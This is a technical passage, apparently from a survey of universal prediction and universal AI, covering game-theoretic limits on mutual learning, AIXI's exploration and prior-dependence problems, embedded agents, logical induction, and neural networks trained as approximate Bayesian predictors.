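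The proof is short for non-random strategies in matching pennies. Take any strategy s that B thinks A might use. Since both players see all past moves, B could use s to work out A's next move and always play the other side. Nachbar calls this strategy the "evil twin" of s. By diversity, A thinks that B might use it. If B did use it while A played s, then by learnability A would learn to predict B's moves and see that s was losing every round. A would then do better to switch. A best response has to remain best after every history that A considers possible, so s is not a best response to A's beliefs. A's best response is therefore always a strategy that B has ruled out.

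For random strategies, the extra step uses the last part of the diversity condition. If a random strategy were nearly optimal, then a non-random strategy that makes only moves to which the random one gives substantial probability would also be nearly optimal. But this non-random strategy has an evil twin.

For example, suppose each player believes that the other uses a deterministic strategy that a program can compute. A program's evil twin is also a program, so no computable strategy is a best response to these beliefs. In the earlier paper *Prediction, Optimization, and Learning in Repeated Games* (1997), Nachbar described the outcome as each player choosing a strategy that the opponent was certain would not be played.

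We could keep learnability and consistency by giving up diversity. Two players who are each certain that the other plays heads with probability 1/2 in every round have consistent beliefs, and each can play as the other expects. But they have assumed the equilibrium that learning was supposed to explain. Diversity would also require them to consider "always heads" and "always tails".

Norman (2022), in *The Possibility of Bayesian Learning in Repeated Games*, replies that Nachbar's learnability condition is stronger than necessary. For play to converge to equilibrium, players only need to be able to learn optimal play, not every strategy they consider possible. Norman shows that this weaker condition is consistent in many of the games that Nachbar's theorem covers, including coordination games, where both players want to make compatible choices. This reply seems good when the players' interests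 largely agree.

Foster and Young (2001), in *On the Impossibility of Predicting the Behavior of Rational Agents*, prove that perfectly rational players can fail to learn to predict each other, without assuming anything about the players' priors or even that they are Bayesian. They start with a two-player game in which one player's gain is the other's loss and every equilibrium gives every action positive probability. They then change each payoff by a small random amount, drawn once from a continuous distribution before play begins. Each player knows only their own payoffs and learns only from the moves. If the changes are small enough, then with probability 1 at least one player never learns to predict the other, and play doesn't come close to equilibrium.

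Suppose that winning with heads is worth 1.03 to A, winning with tails is worth 0.98, and losing is worth nothing. A is indifferent between the two sides only if it assigns a probability of exactly 0.98/2.01, or about 0.4876, to B playing heads. Otherwise, a rational A who cares only about the current round chooses one side with certainty.

If both players choose a side with certainty, they cannot both have forecast well, because good forecasts would have led A to match B's move and B to avoid A's, and both cannot happen at once. So for both to forecast well, at least one must randomise, which a player does only when exactly indifferent between the two sides. A learning rule makes one forecast for each finite history, so it makes only countably many forecasts. The payoffs are drawn from a continuous range, so the probability that any of those forecasts leaves a player exactly indifferent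 is zero.

The proof is longer for players who care about the future, because considerations beyond the current round may affect whether they randomise. Foster and Young show that if both players forecast well over a long enough stretch, neither can expect to gain much, since their expectations are nearly correct and their gains nearly cancel. If one player's next move were almost certain, the other could exploit it for a larger gain. Both must therefore randomise throughout the stretch, which again requires an exact equality that has probability zero.

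This standard is demanding because A has to predict a move that depends on tastes A cannot see. Nachbar accepts that it can be too strong when payoffs are private. Under the alternative standard, A has to predict the play that results from B's general rule for turning payoffs into strategies. A forecast of 1/2 for heads can then be right even if B, knowing their own tastes, is certain to play heads.

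Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2024), in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*, avoid both impossibility results with a class of strategies built on reflective oracles. A reflective oracle is an imaginary device that answers questions about the outputs of programs which may themselves consult that device.

### When an agent predicts its own actions

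An agent's own choices are also part of its world. Hutter's AIXI, an idealised agent that uses a universal mixture to choose the actions with the highest expected reward, doesn't account for this. It treats itself as outside the environment and its actions as inputs to that environment.

In *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) study the most direct alternative, which they call joint AIXI. This agent records its actions and the resulting observations and rewards in one sequence and uses M to predict all of it. It chooses actions by maximising expected reward under M's predictions, which is harder to compute than any hypothesis in M. So even if the outside world is computable, the combined sequence may not be, and the convergence theorem doesn't apply.

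Wyeth and Hutter show how this can go wrong in a simple world where each reward is a bit that copies the agent's last action. The combined sequence of actions and rewards has the same form as the doubled bits discussed earlier, where M can fail to predict the copies. For some sequences of actions, the probability joint AIXI assigns to the whole sequence of rewards falls to zero. AIXI's usual mixture, which takes the actions as given, loses at most a constant number of bits in this world.

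If the agent uses the rescaled version of M instead, it learns any deterministic world, whatever actions it takes, by the earlier theorem on selected bits. Whether it also learns worlds with some randomness is still an open question.

The failure may not matter much in practice. Wyeth and Hutter assume an adversary picks the actions, but joint AIXI picks its own and might never choose a series that misleads it. They don't know whether joint AIXI learns to behave well in reasonable environments.

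Joint prediction also changes how the agent reasons about its choices, because each action becomes evidence about the world. Suppose it gives two hypotheses equal weight. Under the first, the agent presses a button nine times in ten, and pressing it brings a reward. Under the second, the agent presses it one time in ten, and pressing it does harm. When the agent considers pressing the button, the weight of the first hypothesis rises from 1/2 to 9/10, although nothing outside the agent has changed. AIXI would leave both weights at 1/2.

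This can be useful when the world contains similar agents, even though it looks like a mistake in the button example. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) considers two copies of one agent playing a prisoner's dilemma. An agent that treats its choice as independent of its copy's will defect, but one that predicts its own actions together with its surroundings can conclude that its copy will probably choose as it does, and so cooperate. The paper argues that a preference for short programs encourages this reasoning, since one program can describe two similar agents more briefly than two separate programs can. Its convergence results still require a grain of truth, which it also obtains from reflective oracles.

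### Wolpert's limit on inference

In *Constraints on physical reality arising from a formalization of knowledge* (2017), the physicist David Wolpert derives a limit on mutual prediction that does not depend on computability. He begins with a set of possible histories of the whole universe. An inference device consists of two functions of the history. One gives the device's setup, which includes the question it is considering, and the other gives its answer, yes or no. The device infers a quantity if, for each value the quantity can take, there is a setup that guarantees the right answer. In every possible history with that setup, the device answers yes if the quantity has that value and no otherwise.

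The definition covers observing, predicting, remembering and controlling, because it doesn't specify when the device answers. A thermometer with a display, a weather forecaster and a diary could all qualify.

No device can infer everything, because none can infer the opposite of its own answer. To do so, a device would need a setup in which it answers yes exactly when its answer is no. This rules out Laplace's demon, the imaginary being that calculates the whole future from the present positions and velocities of all particles, if the demon is part of the universe it predicts.

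The second theorem, from Wolpert's *Physical limits of inference* (2007), is that two devices cannot each infer the other's answer if they can be set up independently, meaning that every setup of one can occur together with every setup of the other. Suppose two such devices, Alice and Bob, could. Alice has a setup in which she correctly answers "Is Bob's answer yes?", so her answer is the same as his. Bob has a setup in which he correctly answers "Is Alice's answer no?", so his answer is the opposite of hers. Because the setups are independent, some possible history contains both, and in it the two answers would have to be both the same and different.

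The result requires Alice and Bob to choose their questions independently. If something in the universe ensured that they always asked the same question about each other, both could always be right. They could give matching answers when both ask "Is the other's answer yes?" and opposite answers when both ask "Is the other's answer no?"

Wolpert's results don't depend on the laws of physics. They hold even in a finite universe without chaos or quantum effects, and even for devices that can solve the halting problem, so unlimited computing power would not make both players of matching pennies infallible. But the theorem only rules out perfect mutual inference, so Alice and Bob could each still be right about almost everything else, and even about each other most of the time.

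The main criticism of Wolpert's definition is that it counts too many things as inference. Suppose a camera photographs someone at noon, and one corner pixel has a brightness from 0 to 255. We can let that number stand for the question "Is this person's sleepiness at this level?", on the same scale. We can then define the camera's answer as yes when an expert judging the whole photograph would say yes. If the expert is always right, the camera infers sleepiness by Wolpert's definition, even though it only stores a picture and the expertise is in the function we used to define its answer.

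This is a serious problem if we want to use the definition to find out what a system knows. It matters much less for the impossibility theorems, because if this weak kind of inference is impossible, so is any stronger kind that includes it.

Wolpert objects that standard formal theories of knowledge make people logically omniscient. In these theories, someone who learns the product of two huge primes automatically knows the primes, because they follow logically from the product. A realistic predictor needs time to work out such consequences, including what its own program will output.

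### Logical induction

*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen, Critch and colleagues, 2016) describes a computable reasoner that is uncertain about logical facts and has limited self-knowledge. Each day it assigns probabilities to mathematical statements, such as "the millionth digit of π is 7", while a separate process proves more and more theorems.

The probabilities act as prices in an imaginary market, where a share in a statement pays 1 if the statement is true and 0 if it is false. The reasoner satisfies the logical induction criterion if no trader with a reasonably fast (polynomial-time) program can make unlimited profits at the reasoner's prices while risking only a limited amount. We calculate a trader's profits under every assignment of truth values consistent with the theorems proved so far.

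Garrabrant and colleagues give a program that meets this criterion. Each day, it simulates a growing collection of traders and looks for prices at which their combined trades cannot make a profit. Such prices always exist because the traders' purchases must vary continuously with the prices. This continuity rules out the sudden switch that made the adversarial environment at the start of this section impossible to predict.

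The criterion guarantees that the reasoner eventually has accurate beliefs about its own current beliefs, to within a small margin. For any series of statements that a fast program can list, one for each day, if the reasoner gives today's statement a probability of 0.7 and the day is late enough, it is almost certain that this probability is between 0.6 and 0.8. The reasoner also comes to trust its future beliefs. Roughly, its current probability for a statement, conditional on its later giving that statement a probability of at least 0.9, is about 0.9 or more.

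The margin is necessary because the reasoner can consider a statement that means "my probability for this statement today is below 1/2". Each day's version is true only when that day's probability is below 1/2, just as the adversarial environment outputs a 1 only when the predictor's probability of a 1 is below 1/2. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that the reasoner's probabilities for these statements converge to 1/2. The reasoner then knows that its probability is close to 1/2, but not whether it is below. It can settle each day's statement later, once the theorem-proving process has checked what the probability was.

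If the axioms place no constraints on a sequence of bits, the reasoner's beliefs about that sequence dominate M in the limit. Its beliefs on any particular day do not, and the criterion allows them to be badly wrong for any finite time. The known program is also far too slow for interesting problems. Because the program is computable, Putnam's recipe still produces a computable sequence that its daily forecasts never learn to predict. The criterion guarantees only that no fast trader can make unlimited profits from those failures.

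## What can a universal agent learn about an environment it acts in?

A predictor receives the next bit regardless of what it forecast, but an agent sees only the results of the actions it takes. An agent that never opens a door may never find out what is behind it, but opening the door may be a mistake that the agent can't undo.

### AIXI

At each step, an agent takes an action and then receives an observation and a reward between 0 and 1. An environment now assigns probabilities to the next observation and reward, based on the history and the latest action. The mixture is still a weighted average of environments, but it takes the actions as inputs, so an environment gains weight only by assigning a high probability to the observations and rewards that followed the agent's actions.

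Adding up rewards forever could give an infinite total, so the agent discounts later ones. With a discount factor of 0.9, each step counts 0.9 times as much as the step before. The value of a policy is its expected discounted reward, scaled to lie between 0 and 1. The effective horizon is the number of initial steps that account for nearly all the total weight. With a factor of 0.9, the first 66 steps account for all but a thousandth of it.

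AIXI is the policy with the highest value under the mixture that gives each environment ν the weight 2^(−K(ν)). After any history, a policy's value under the mixture is the average of its values in the individual environments, weighted by the updated weights. AIXI takes the first action of the policy with the highest average. It takes into account what it would learn from its actions, so it explores when it expects the information to raise later reward by more than the reward it gives up. AIXI is even harder to compute than M's predictions. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* proves that AIXI is not limit-computable, although for any fixed margin, some limit-computable policy comes within that margin of its value.

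### Convergence on the agent's own path

Domination still holds, meaning that for any series of actions, the mixture gives the resulting observations and rewards at least w(μ) times the probability that the true environment μ gives them. The mixture's predictions therefore converge to the truth along the history the agent produces, and so does its estimate of the value of the policy the agent follows. Leike stresses that the convergence theorem does not cover policies the agent doesn't follow.

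Consider an agent that can pull one of two levers at each step and knows that lever A always yields a reward of 0.5. It assigns probability 0.01 to lever B always yielding 1 and 0.99 to B always yielding 0. With a discount factor of 0.9, trying B once lowers the expected immediate reward by 0.49 and raises the expected later reward by only 0.01 × 0.5 × 9 = 0.045. The agent therefore pulls A forever, and its probability that B yields 1 stays at 0.01. If B does yield 1, the agent misses half the available reward at every step, even though it perfectly predicts each reward it receives. With a discount factor of 0.999, the expected later gain would be about 5, and the agent would try B at once.

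Making the agent more patient does not solve the problem in general. Laurent Orseau proved that, for any computable discounting, AIXI fails to approach the best value in some computable environment. He called this the "good enough effect". In the first environment of the proof, one action always gives a reward of 1/2, while the other leads into a corridor with no reward for a whole effective horizon.

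1. Suppose AIXI entered the corridor infinitely often. Each time, the true value of what it was doing would be close to zero, and by the convergence result AIXI's own estimate would also approach zero.
2. But this environment is deterministic, so its weight never falls below its prior weight w. AIXI could get 1/2 there by avoiding the corridor, so its estimate for its best policy is always at least w/2.
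3. These two facts conflict, so AIXI stops exploring after some step.
4. A second environment is identical up to that step, but from then on the neglected action leads to a reward of 1 at every step. AIXI never tries it and loses 1/2 forever.

AIXI can make good use of another policy's exploration, though. Suppose an exploring policy produces histories on which some policies approach the best value in every environment of the class. Hutter proved that a Bayesian agent that takes over on those histories also approaches the best value.

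### Two doors

In the lever example, the agent could have learned the truth by giving up a little reward. Now suppose it stands in a corridor where it receives a reward of 1/2 per step, with a door on the left and another on the right. Behind one door the reward is 1 at every step, and behind the other it is 0. Neither door opens from the other side, and nothing in the corridor indicates which is which.

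| Policy | Average reward if the left door is the trap | Average reward if the right door is the trap |
|---|---|---|
| Open the left door | 0 | 1 |
| Open the right door | 1 | 0 |
| Toss a coin | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Stay in the corridor | 1/2 | 1/2 |

No other policy does better in both worlds. Until a door opens, the two worlds produce the same data, so the agent behaves the same way in both and gets a reward of 1/2 per step in each. Afterwards, the same choice of door gives 1 in one world and 0 in the other. The expected rewards in the two worlds therefore add up to 1 at every step. An agent that knew which world it was in would get 1 per step, so every policy averages at least 1/2 less than that in one of the worlds.

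Both worlds have short programs, so every universal mixture includes them. No agent can therefore guarantee near-optimal reward in all computable environments. The convergence theorem still holds, and an agent behind the wrong door soon predicts with near certainty that it will keep receiving zeros.

The AI alignment researcher Vanessa Kosoy makes this point in a 2023 overview of her research programme, which seeks a mathematical theory of intelligent agents. In her version, two actions lead to permanent rewards of −1 and +1 respectively, and a second environment swaps the rewards. No class of environments that contains both can have a regret bound, where regret is the reward an agent loses compared with the best policy. She adds that the problem is especially acute when an environment contains other agents, because those agents remember what has happened to them.

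One commenter on Kosoy's overview replies that living things cope with traps. People evolved a fear of cliff edges through many earlier deaths, and science lets us test a theory that predicts a disaster by checking its less dangerous predictions first. This seems right for worlds regular enough that traps come with some warning. It does not restore a guarantee for all computable environments, because some, like the world with the two doors, allow no safe test.

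Even without traps, agents are much worse off than predictors. Kosoy describes a terminal that gives a reward only after the agent enters the right password and allows unlimited attempts. A random 20-bit password adds only about 20 bits to the environment's description and takes 20 steps to type. But there are about a million possible passwords, so finding the right one takes about half a million attempts on average.

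If a predictor initially assigns equal probability to every password, its total log loss on the outcomes of those attempts is only 20 bits, because it predicts that each attempt will fail and is nearly always right. Its loss can be this low even with half a million failures, because each failed attempt rules out only one password.

### Priors that make AIXI obey a dogma

A poor choice of universal machine adds at most a constant to a predictor's total loss, but it can determine everything an agent ever does. Leike and Hutter showed the effect on agents by constructing a "dogmatic prior" for any computable, non-random policy π.

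For each environment ν, the construction adds a punishing version that behaves exactly like ν as long as the agent follows π, but gives a reward of 0 forever once the agent departs from π. The new mixture gives a small share ε of its weight to the original mixture and the rest to the punishing versions, and it is still universal.

Suppose π is "do nothing", ε is 1/1000 and doing nothing has an expected value of 0.2 under the original mixture. The punishing versions make the same predictions as the ordinary ones while the agent does nothing, so the expected value is also 0.2 under the new mixture. Any other action has an expected value of at most 1/1000 × 1 + 999/1000 × 0 = 0.001. AIXI therefore does nothing unless the expected value of doing nothing falls to 0.001 or below. Its experience cannot correct the belief that other actions will be punished, because it would have to take one to tell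 the ordinary and punishing versions apart.

This mixture predicts nearly as well as the original. It gives all data at least 1/1000 of the probability that the original gives, so its total log loss is at most ten bits higher. But the same change of prior can make an agent lose almost all the reward it could have had.

Other universal priors cause different failures. An "indifference prior" scrambles the agent's first m actions with random bits before the environment receives them. All actions then have the same expected results, so if the agent cares only about those m steps, every policy is optimal. A "Gödel prior" disables AIXItl, Hutter's computable version of AIXI. AIXItl runs a program only if it can prove that the program's claims about its own value are sound. For one universal machine, it can't prove this for any program from the usual axioms of arithmetic, so it has nothing to run.

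These results undermine the main claims that AIXI is optimal. One claim was that AIXI is Pareto optimal, meaning that no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in some. Leike proves that every policy has this property in the class of all computable environments. If a rival does better than π somewhere, the two must act differently after some history. A computable environment can reproduce that history, then pay 1 forever to an agent that acts as π does and 0 forever to one that acts as the rival does. (If they act at random, it rewards an action that π is more likely to take.)

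The Legg-Hutter intelligence measure averages a policy's value over all environments, weighted by a universal prior. AIXI has the highest possible score by definition when it uses the same prior as the measure. When the priors differ, AIXI's score can be arbitrarily close to the lowest possible, and for some prior, a policy of doing nothing scores almost as high as any policy can. Natural machines might not produce such priors, but nobody has found a principle for deciding which machines are natural.

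### What exploration can achieve

A weaker goal is for the agent to eventually act almost as well as possible from whatever situation it is in by then. A policy is asymptotically optimal if, in every environment of the class, the gap between its value and the best value still available goes to zero. An agent can fall into a trap and still meet this definition. Every policy has value 0 behind the wrong door, so an agent there is optimal whatever it does.

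An asymptotically optimal agent can never permanently stop exploring, because the environment might change afterwards. It must also sometimes explore for a whole effective horizon, since a reward may take that long to reach. Lattimore and Hutter showed in 2011 that, as a result, no deterministic policy is strongly asymptotically optimal in all computable environments. Strong asymptotic optimality requires the gap between the policy's value and the optimal value to go to zero with probability 1. Some deterministic policies are weakly asymptotically optimal, which means that the gap averaged over time goes to zero. But no deterministic policy can do even this if the effective horizon grows in proportion to the agent's age, because each long exploration then takes up a fixed share of its life so far.

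Lattimore's agent BayesExp is weakly asymptotically optimal when the horizon grows more slowly than that. It acts like AIXI until the information it could expect to gain by exploring exceeds a threshold, then ignores rewards and seeks information for an effective horizon. The threshold falls over time, so the agent keeps returning to questions that AIXI would abandon.

William Thompson proposed Thompson sampling in 1933 for much simpler problems. An agent that uses it explores by drawing one environment at random according to its current weights, following the best policy for that environment for an effective horizon, and then drawing again. Leike proves that the agent's expected gap goes to zero in every environment of any countable class.

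The argument is simplest for deterministic environments. If the agent draws an environment that overestimates the rewards, the actual rewards fall short and that environment loses its weight. An environment that underestimates them may keep its weight while the agent acts as if it were true. But the true environment never loses its weight, so the agent keeps drawing it from time to time, and the higher rewards it then receives rule out the environment that underestimated them. Strong asymptotic optimality is not guaranteed, because the agent may have to finish a pointless exploration after it would have been better to turn back. This can happen infinitely often, though ever more rarely.

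If the agent can always recover from its mistakes and the discounting meets mild conditions, asymptotic optimality also implies that the average reward lost per step goes to zero. This does not hold in general because some environments contain traps, from which the agent cannot recover.

Exploration can lose more reward than it gains, even without traps. Suppose an agent has 1,001 levers and 1,000 pulls. The first lever always gives a reward of 0.99, one of the others always gives 1, and the rest give nothing. A Bayesian agent that considers all the possibilities equally likely pulls the first lever every time and gets 10 less in total than an agent that knows the best lever. Thompson sampling, with a new draw after each pull, tries about 500 worthless levers on average before it finds the best one, and loses about 500. It then gets 1 per pull instead of 0.99, but it would need about 50,000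 more pulls to catch up with the Bayesian agent.

### A universal agent without a model of the world

AIXI, BayesExp and Thompson sampling use hypotheses about the environment to plan. Many practical learning systems are instead "model-free", meaning they learn directly how much reward an action tends to bring. *A Model-Free Universal AI* (Kim and Lee, 2026) presents AIQI, the first model-free agent proven to be near-optimal in general environments.

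AIQI uses a Bayesian mixture to predict, for each possible action, its total discounted reward over the next H steps, given the history. It usually takes the action with the highest prediction, but with a small probability τ it picks an action at random. It doesn't need to plan. As the predictions become accurate for its current behaviour, choosing the action with the highest prediction improves that behaviour, and the predictions then adjust to the new behaviour.

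The agent learns each total only H steps later, so AIQI uses N separate predictors in rotation, with N larger than H. Each predictor receives one total every N steps, and its last total is known by the time its turn comes again.

Kim and Lee prove that, with probability 1, AIQI's gap eventually stays below any chosen margin. For a margin of 0.1 and a discount factor of 0.9, their conditions allow a random action once in 1,000 steps, a horizon H of 66 steps, 104 predictors, and totals rounded down to the nearest thousandth. This does not contradict Lattimore and Hutter's theorem, because AIQI sometimes acts at random. AIQI also comes within the same margin of the best value under AIXI's mixture, on the histories that AIQI produces.

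The proof assumes a grain of truth, meaning that the class of predictors includes the true probabilities of AIQI's own future rewards. Those probabilities depend on AIQI's policy and therefore on the predictors themselves. Reflective oracles, which answer questions about programs that may consult the same oracle, provide a class that meets this condition. AIXI doesn't face this circularity because its hypotheses take its actions as given.

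AIQI is also worse than AIXI at learning from another agent's experience. Given a history that another policy produced, it may learn how much reward each action brings when that policy chooses the later actions. An action that is excellent when followed by the right actions will look poor if the earlier agent always followed it with bad ones. Kim and Lee show that AIQI can therefore fail in cases where AIXI would approach the best value.

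Constant random exploration is dangerous when the agent can still reach a trap. If AIQI has two actions and one always leads to permanent zero reward, it takes that action by accident after about 2,000 steps on average, even if it knew the danger from the start. The theorem permits this because, with a discount factor of 0.9, a small chance of disaster at each step barely lowers the value beforehand, and afterwards no action can earn any reward.

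### Predicting what to do

Ortega's *Universal Artificial Intelligence as Imitation* (2026) drops reward maximisation as the foundation of a universal agent. AIXI uses a mixture of hypotheses about how the world responds to actions, and chooses its actions by maximising reward. Ortega's agent instead uses a mixture of programs that each generate the whole history of an interaction, including the actions. It draws a program at random according to the current weights and takes the action that program would produce next, treating rewards like any other observation.

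The weights change only in response to observations, not the agent's own actions, whereas joint AIXI treats its own choices as evidence, as in the earlier button example. If an agent that draws its actions from the weights also treated them as evidence, it would tend to repeat whatever it happened to do, without having learned anything about the world.

The rule stops the agent from reinforcing a habit by treating its own actions as evidence, but it doesn't determine which habit is right. If two hypotheses predict the same observations but different actions by the agent, their relative weights never change from the prior. To choose between them, the agent needs demonstrations by other people, whose actions count as evidence because the agent receives them as observations.

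Ortega proves an error bound for an agent whose own turns are randomly mixed with demonstrations. At each turn, a coin toss decides whether the agent is shown an action or must supply one. When it must supply one, the target is the action it would have been shown. The coin must be independent of that action given the history, and the agent must not be able to predict the toss. The shown actions are then a fair sample of those the agent has to supply, so the usual bound on prediction error also applies to the agent's own actions.

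Suppose the true source has weight 2⁻¹⁰⁰ and always has a single right action. If a fair coin decides whether the agent acts or sees a demonstration, its expected number of mistakes is at most 69.3. If the agent acts nine times in ten, it sees fewer demonstrations per action, and the limit is nine times as high, or about 624.

The conditions fail if a teacher demonstrates only the easy cases, or if the agent can tell whether it is being shown an action or asked for one. The agent can then predict the demonstrations well and still act badly. Ortega also states that the theorem guarantees neither high reward nor safety, since the agent learns to do whatever the source would have done. A demonstrator who knows which of the two doors is safe can show the agent without anyone opening the wrong one. But the bound limits only the expected number of mistakes, so the agent could still open the wrong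 door.

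## Can real learning systems be modelled as universal predictors?

Nobody can run M, but people train neural networks, including language models, to predict the next symbol of a sequence, usually with log loss as the training score. A neural network is a program with many adjustable numbers, called parameters, which training changes step by step to lower the loss. If the training sequences come from many sources, the predictor with the lowest expected loss is the Bayesian mixture over those sources.

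### Why log loss leads to a mixture

The three-hypothesis example from the first section shows why. Suppose we train a network on millions of sequences, half from "all ones", a quarter from "alternating" and a quarter from the fair coin, without telling it which source produced each one. Out of every 16 sequences, about nine begin with 1, 1. Eight of these come from "all ones" and one from the coin, so the next bit is a 1 in 8.5 of the nine on average. A predictor therefore minimises its expected log loss by giving a 1 the probability 8.5/9, or 17/18, which is the mixture's forecast in the earlier table. The mixture's forecast also minimises expected log loss after every other string, so the network can learn these forecasts by reducing its log loss, without anyone programming Bayes' rule into it.

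In general, the expected total log loss of a predictor ρ on such data is the entropy of the mixture ξ plus the relative entropy D(ξ‖ρ) over whole sequences. The entropy does not depend on ρ, and the relative entropy is zero only if ρ assigns the same probability as ξ to every string the sources can produce.

*Algorithmic Compression via Pretrained Neural Networks* (Genewein, Grau-Moya and colleagues, 2026) reviews the research that grew out of this argument, which it credits to Pedro Ortega and colleagues. After training, the parameters stay fixed, so the network can adapt to a new sequence only through its internal activity as it reads. The argument explains this adaptation, known as in-context learning, as Bayesian updating that the network learned to do during training.

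The argument assumes that the network can represent the mixture, that training finds it, and that there is enough data. It doesn't constrain what the network does with strings that the training sources never produce. If the sources are random programs for a universal machine, the mixture is M, apart from the time and length limits needed to run the programs in practice.

### Networks trained on random programs

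In *Learning Universal Predictors*, Grau-Moya, Genewein and colleagues (2024) tried to train neural networks to be universal predictors. They generated random programs in BrainPhoque, a language with seven instructions that move along a memory tape, change the numbers on it, jump and print. Each program ran for 1,000 steps with 200 memory cells and could print up to 256 symbols. They trained five kinds of network, in three sizes each, on the programs' output for 500,000 rounds of 128 sequences, or 64 million sequences in total. These included transformers, the design behind current language models, which can look back at all the earlier symbols, and LSTMs, which read one symbol at a time and keep a running memory.

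They prove that as the limits on the programs rise, the ideal result of training approaches the normalized version of M. They also prove that, under mild conditions, the programs need not come from fair coin tosses, a result close to Sterkenburg's earlier theorem about biased tosses. That freedom is useful in practice because most random programs print nothing of interest. Choosing each instruction with probabilities that depend on the previous ones gave 137 times as many interesting programs.

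Nobody could compare the networks with M directly, so Grau-Moya and colleagues compared them with an upper limit on M's loss that follows from the prior probability of the program that generated each string. All the networks had a lower loss than this limit on average, without seeing the programs. But the limit is loose, since many other programs may print the same string, so the result doesn't show how close the networks came to M.

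The better evidence comes from sources for which we can compute the exact mixture. In a variable-order Markov source, each bit's probability depends on a number of preceding bits that varies with the context. The Context Tree Weighting algorithm computes the exact Bayesian forecasts for these sources. Grau-Moya and colleagues trained transformers and LSTMs on such data, and the largest of them matched the algorithm on sequences of 256 bits. On sequences of 1,024 bits, the LSTMs got somewhat worse and the transformers failed, while the exact algorithm works at any length. A network can therefore match the Bayesian predictor at the lengths it was trained on without learning a method that works on longer sequences.

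Networks trained on random programs also did a little better than chance on 15 algorithmic tasks, such as arithmetic and reversing strings. Grau-Moya and colleagues say they cannot guarantee that their networks are universal, as M is.

### From coin tosses to language models

Genewein and colleagues describe other sources where an exact comparison is possible. LSTMs trained on coins of different biases reproduce the exact Bayesian forecasts, and researchers can match their internal states to the running counts of heads and tails. On a harder source, a coin whose bias changes at hidden moments, the trained networks' total regret over 256 tosses differed from the exact algorithm's by about 0.01 nats, or 0.014 bits. There are several ways of drawing the moments of change, each with its own exact algorithm. Networks trained on one way did worse on another, as the exact algorithm for the first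 way does. So these networks learned the specific prior in their training data.

Nobody can compute the exact mixture for large language models, so the evidence about them is indirect. Any predictor can be turned into a compression program whose output length in bits is about equal to the predictor's log loss. Chinchilla 70B, a language model trained on text, compresses image data to 48.0 per cent of its size, against 61.7 per cent for the image format PNG, and audio to 21.0 per cent, against 30.3 per cent for the audio format FLAC. These figures exclude the size of the model itself, which would make the compressed file about 140 times as large as the original gigabyte of data. Genewein and colleagues take the compression results as a sign that the model has learned general ways of finding patterns.

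The effect depends on scale, training data, or both. Transformers with a few million parameters or fewer, trained on text, roughly doubled the size of the image data when used to compress it. Heurtel-Depeiges, Ruoss and colleagues (2025) found in *Compression via Pre-Trained Transformers* that small networks can compress several kinds of data well if trained on them, but transfer only weakly to other kinds.

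*Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* (2026) objects that good compression is weak evidence that a system resembles M. A compressor can do well by exploiting frequent symbols and repeated phrases, so a low log loss does not show that a model weights programs by 2 to the minus their length. This seems right, since an ordinary compressor treats the digits of π like random digits even though a very short program generates them.

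There is also direct evidence against exact Bayesian behaviour. Suppose the order of the data doesn't matter, as with tosses of a single coin. If a Bayesian predictor draws further tosses from its own forecasts and updates on them, its forecasts should not drift on average. Fabian Falck and colleagues tested this on leading language models and found systematic violations. Genewein and colleagues reply that the theory predicts Bayesian behaviour only at the optimum of training, which real networks do not reach. The reply is fair, but we can conclude little about real networks from the theory until someone works out what happens near the optimum.

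The theory can also serve as a reference point. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin et al., 2026) places AI systems on a continuum of machine intelligence whose endpoint is Universal AI, the theory to which M and AIXI belong. The paper describes this endpoint as well understood and uses it as formal grounding for discussing how AI might develop beyond human level. This does not require present systems to be close to M, but knowing the endpoint does not tell us how far a given system is from it, and even AIXI can fail badly with the wrong prior.

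### Small average error, large error in rare environments

Li and Teng, in *Approximate Solomonoff Induction*, study predictors ρ that come close to the mixture ξ without matching it. Let η be D(ξ‖ρ) in bits, which is the average extra log loss per training sequence that ρ incurs compared with the best possible predictor. This loss is summed over the whole sequence, so η = 0.01 is a demanding standard.

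In an environment with prior weight w, the exact mixture's expected total squared error is at most ln(1/w). For ρ, Li and Teng prove a limit of about

1.1 · (log₂(1/w) + η/w).

With universal weights, 1/w is about 2^K(μ), so the second term is of order η·2^K(μ). This limit therefore grows exponentially with the environment's complexity, while the exact mixture's limit grows in proportion to it.

The following construction shows that the error can really be that large.

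1. Choose an environment that prints one fixed sequence, and a prefix of that sequence to which ξ gives a small probability q.
2. Let ρ copy ξ everywhere except at the N steps of the sequence that follow the prefix. There ρ gives each bit probability 1/2.
3. A training sequence begins with the prefix with probability q, and each spoiled prediction then adds at most one bit of relative entropy. The total is at most N·q, so we can choose N = η/q, rounded down.
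4. In the chosen environment the prefix always occurs, so every spoiled prediction is made. Each has a squared error of 1/2.

The table gives the results for η = 0.01. The third column assumes that the environment's own weight is about q.

| Probability of the prefix | Spoiled predictions | Exact mixture's limit on total error | Error on the spoiled predictions | Most they can add to the average error |
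|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2⁻¹⁰ | 10 | 6.9 | 5 | 0.0049 |
| 2⁻²⁰ | 10,485 | 13.9 | 5,242.5 | 0.0050 |

If the prefix is a thousand times rarer, the predictor can make a thousand times as many bad predictions for the same increase in training loss. The average error hardly changes because the environments where those predictions occur have so little weight.

Li and Teng prove this last point in general. If we average over environments according to the prior, the squared error of ρ equals that of ξ plus the expected squared difference between their forecasts on the training distribution. The extra error is therefore at most (ln 2)·η on average, which is 0.0069 here.

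For the universal mixture, the larger error is possible in infinitely many environments. Each prints m 1s, then a 0, then m bits that no program much shorter than m bits can print, and then 0s forever. The opening 1s mark in advance where the prefix, the part before the endless 0s, will end. The mixture therefore gives the prefix a probability within a constant factor of the environment's own weight, and the error reaches the order of η·2^K(μ).

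This construction deliberately spoils the predictions where errors do the most damage, and a trained network's errors may be spread more evenly. But training on log loss puts almost no pressure on a network to remove such errors, and a benchmark that averages over common tasks would not reveal them. Li and Teng suggest that this helps explain how models with strong average scores can still do badly on rare tasks.

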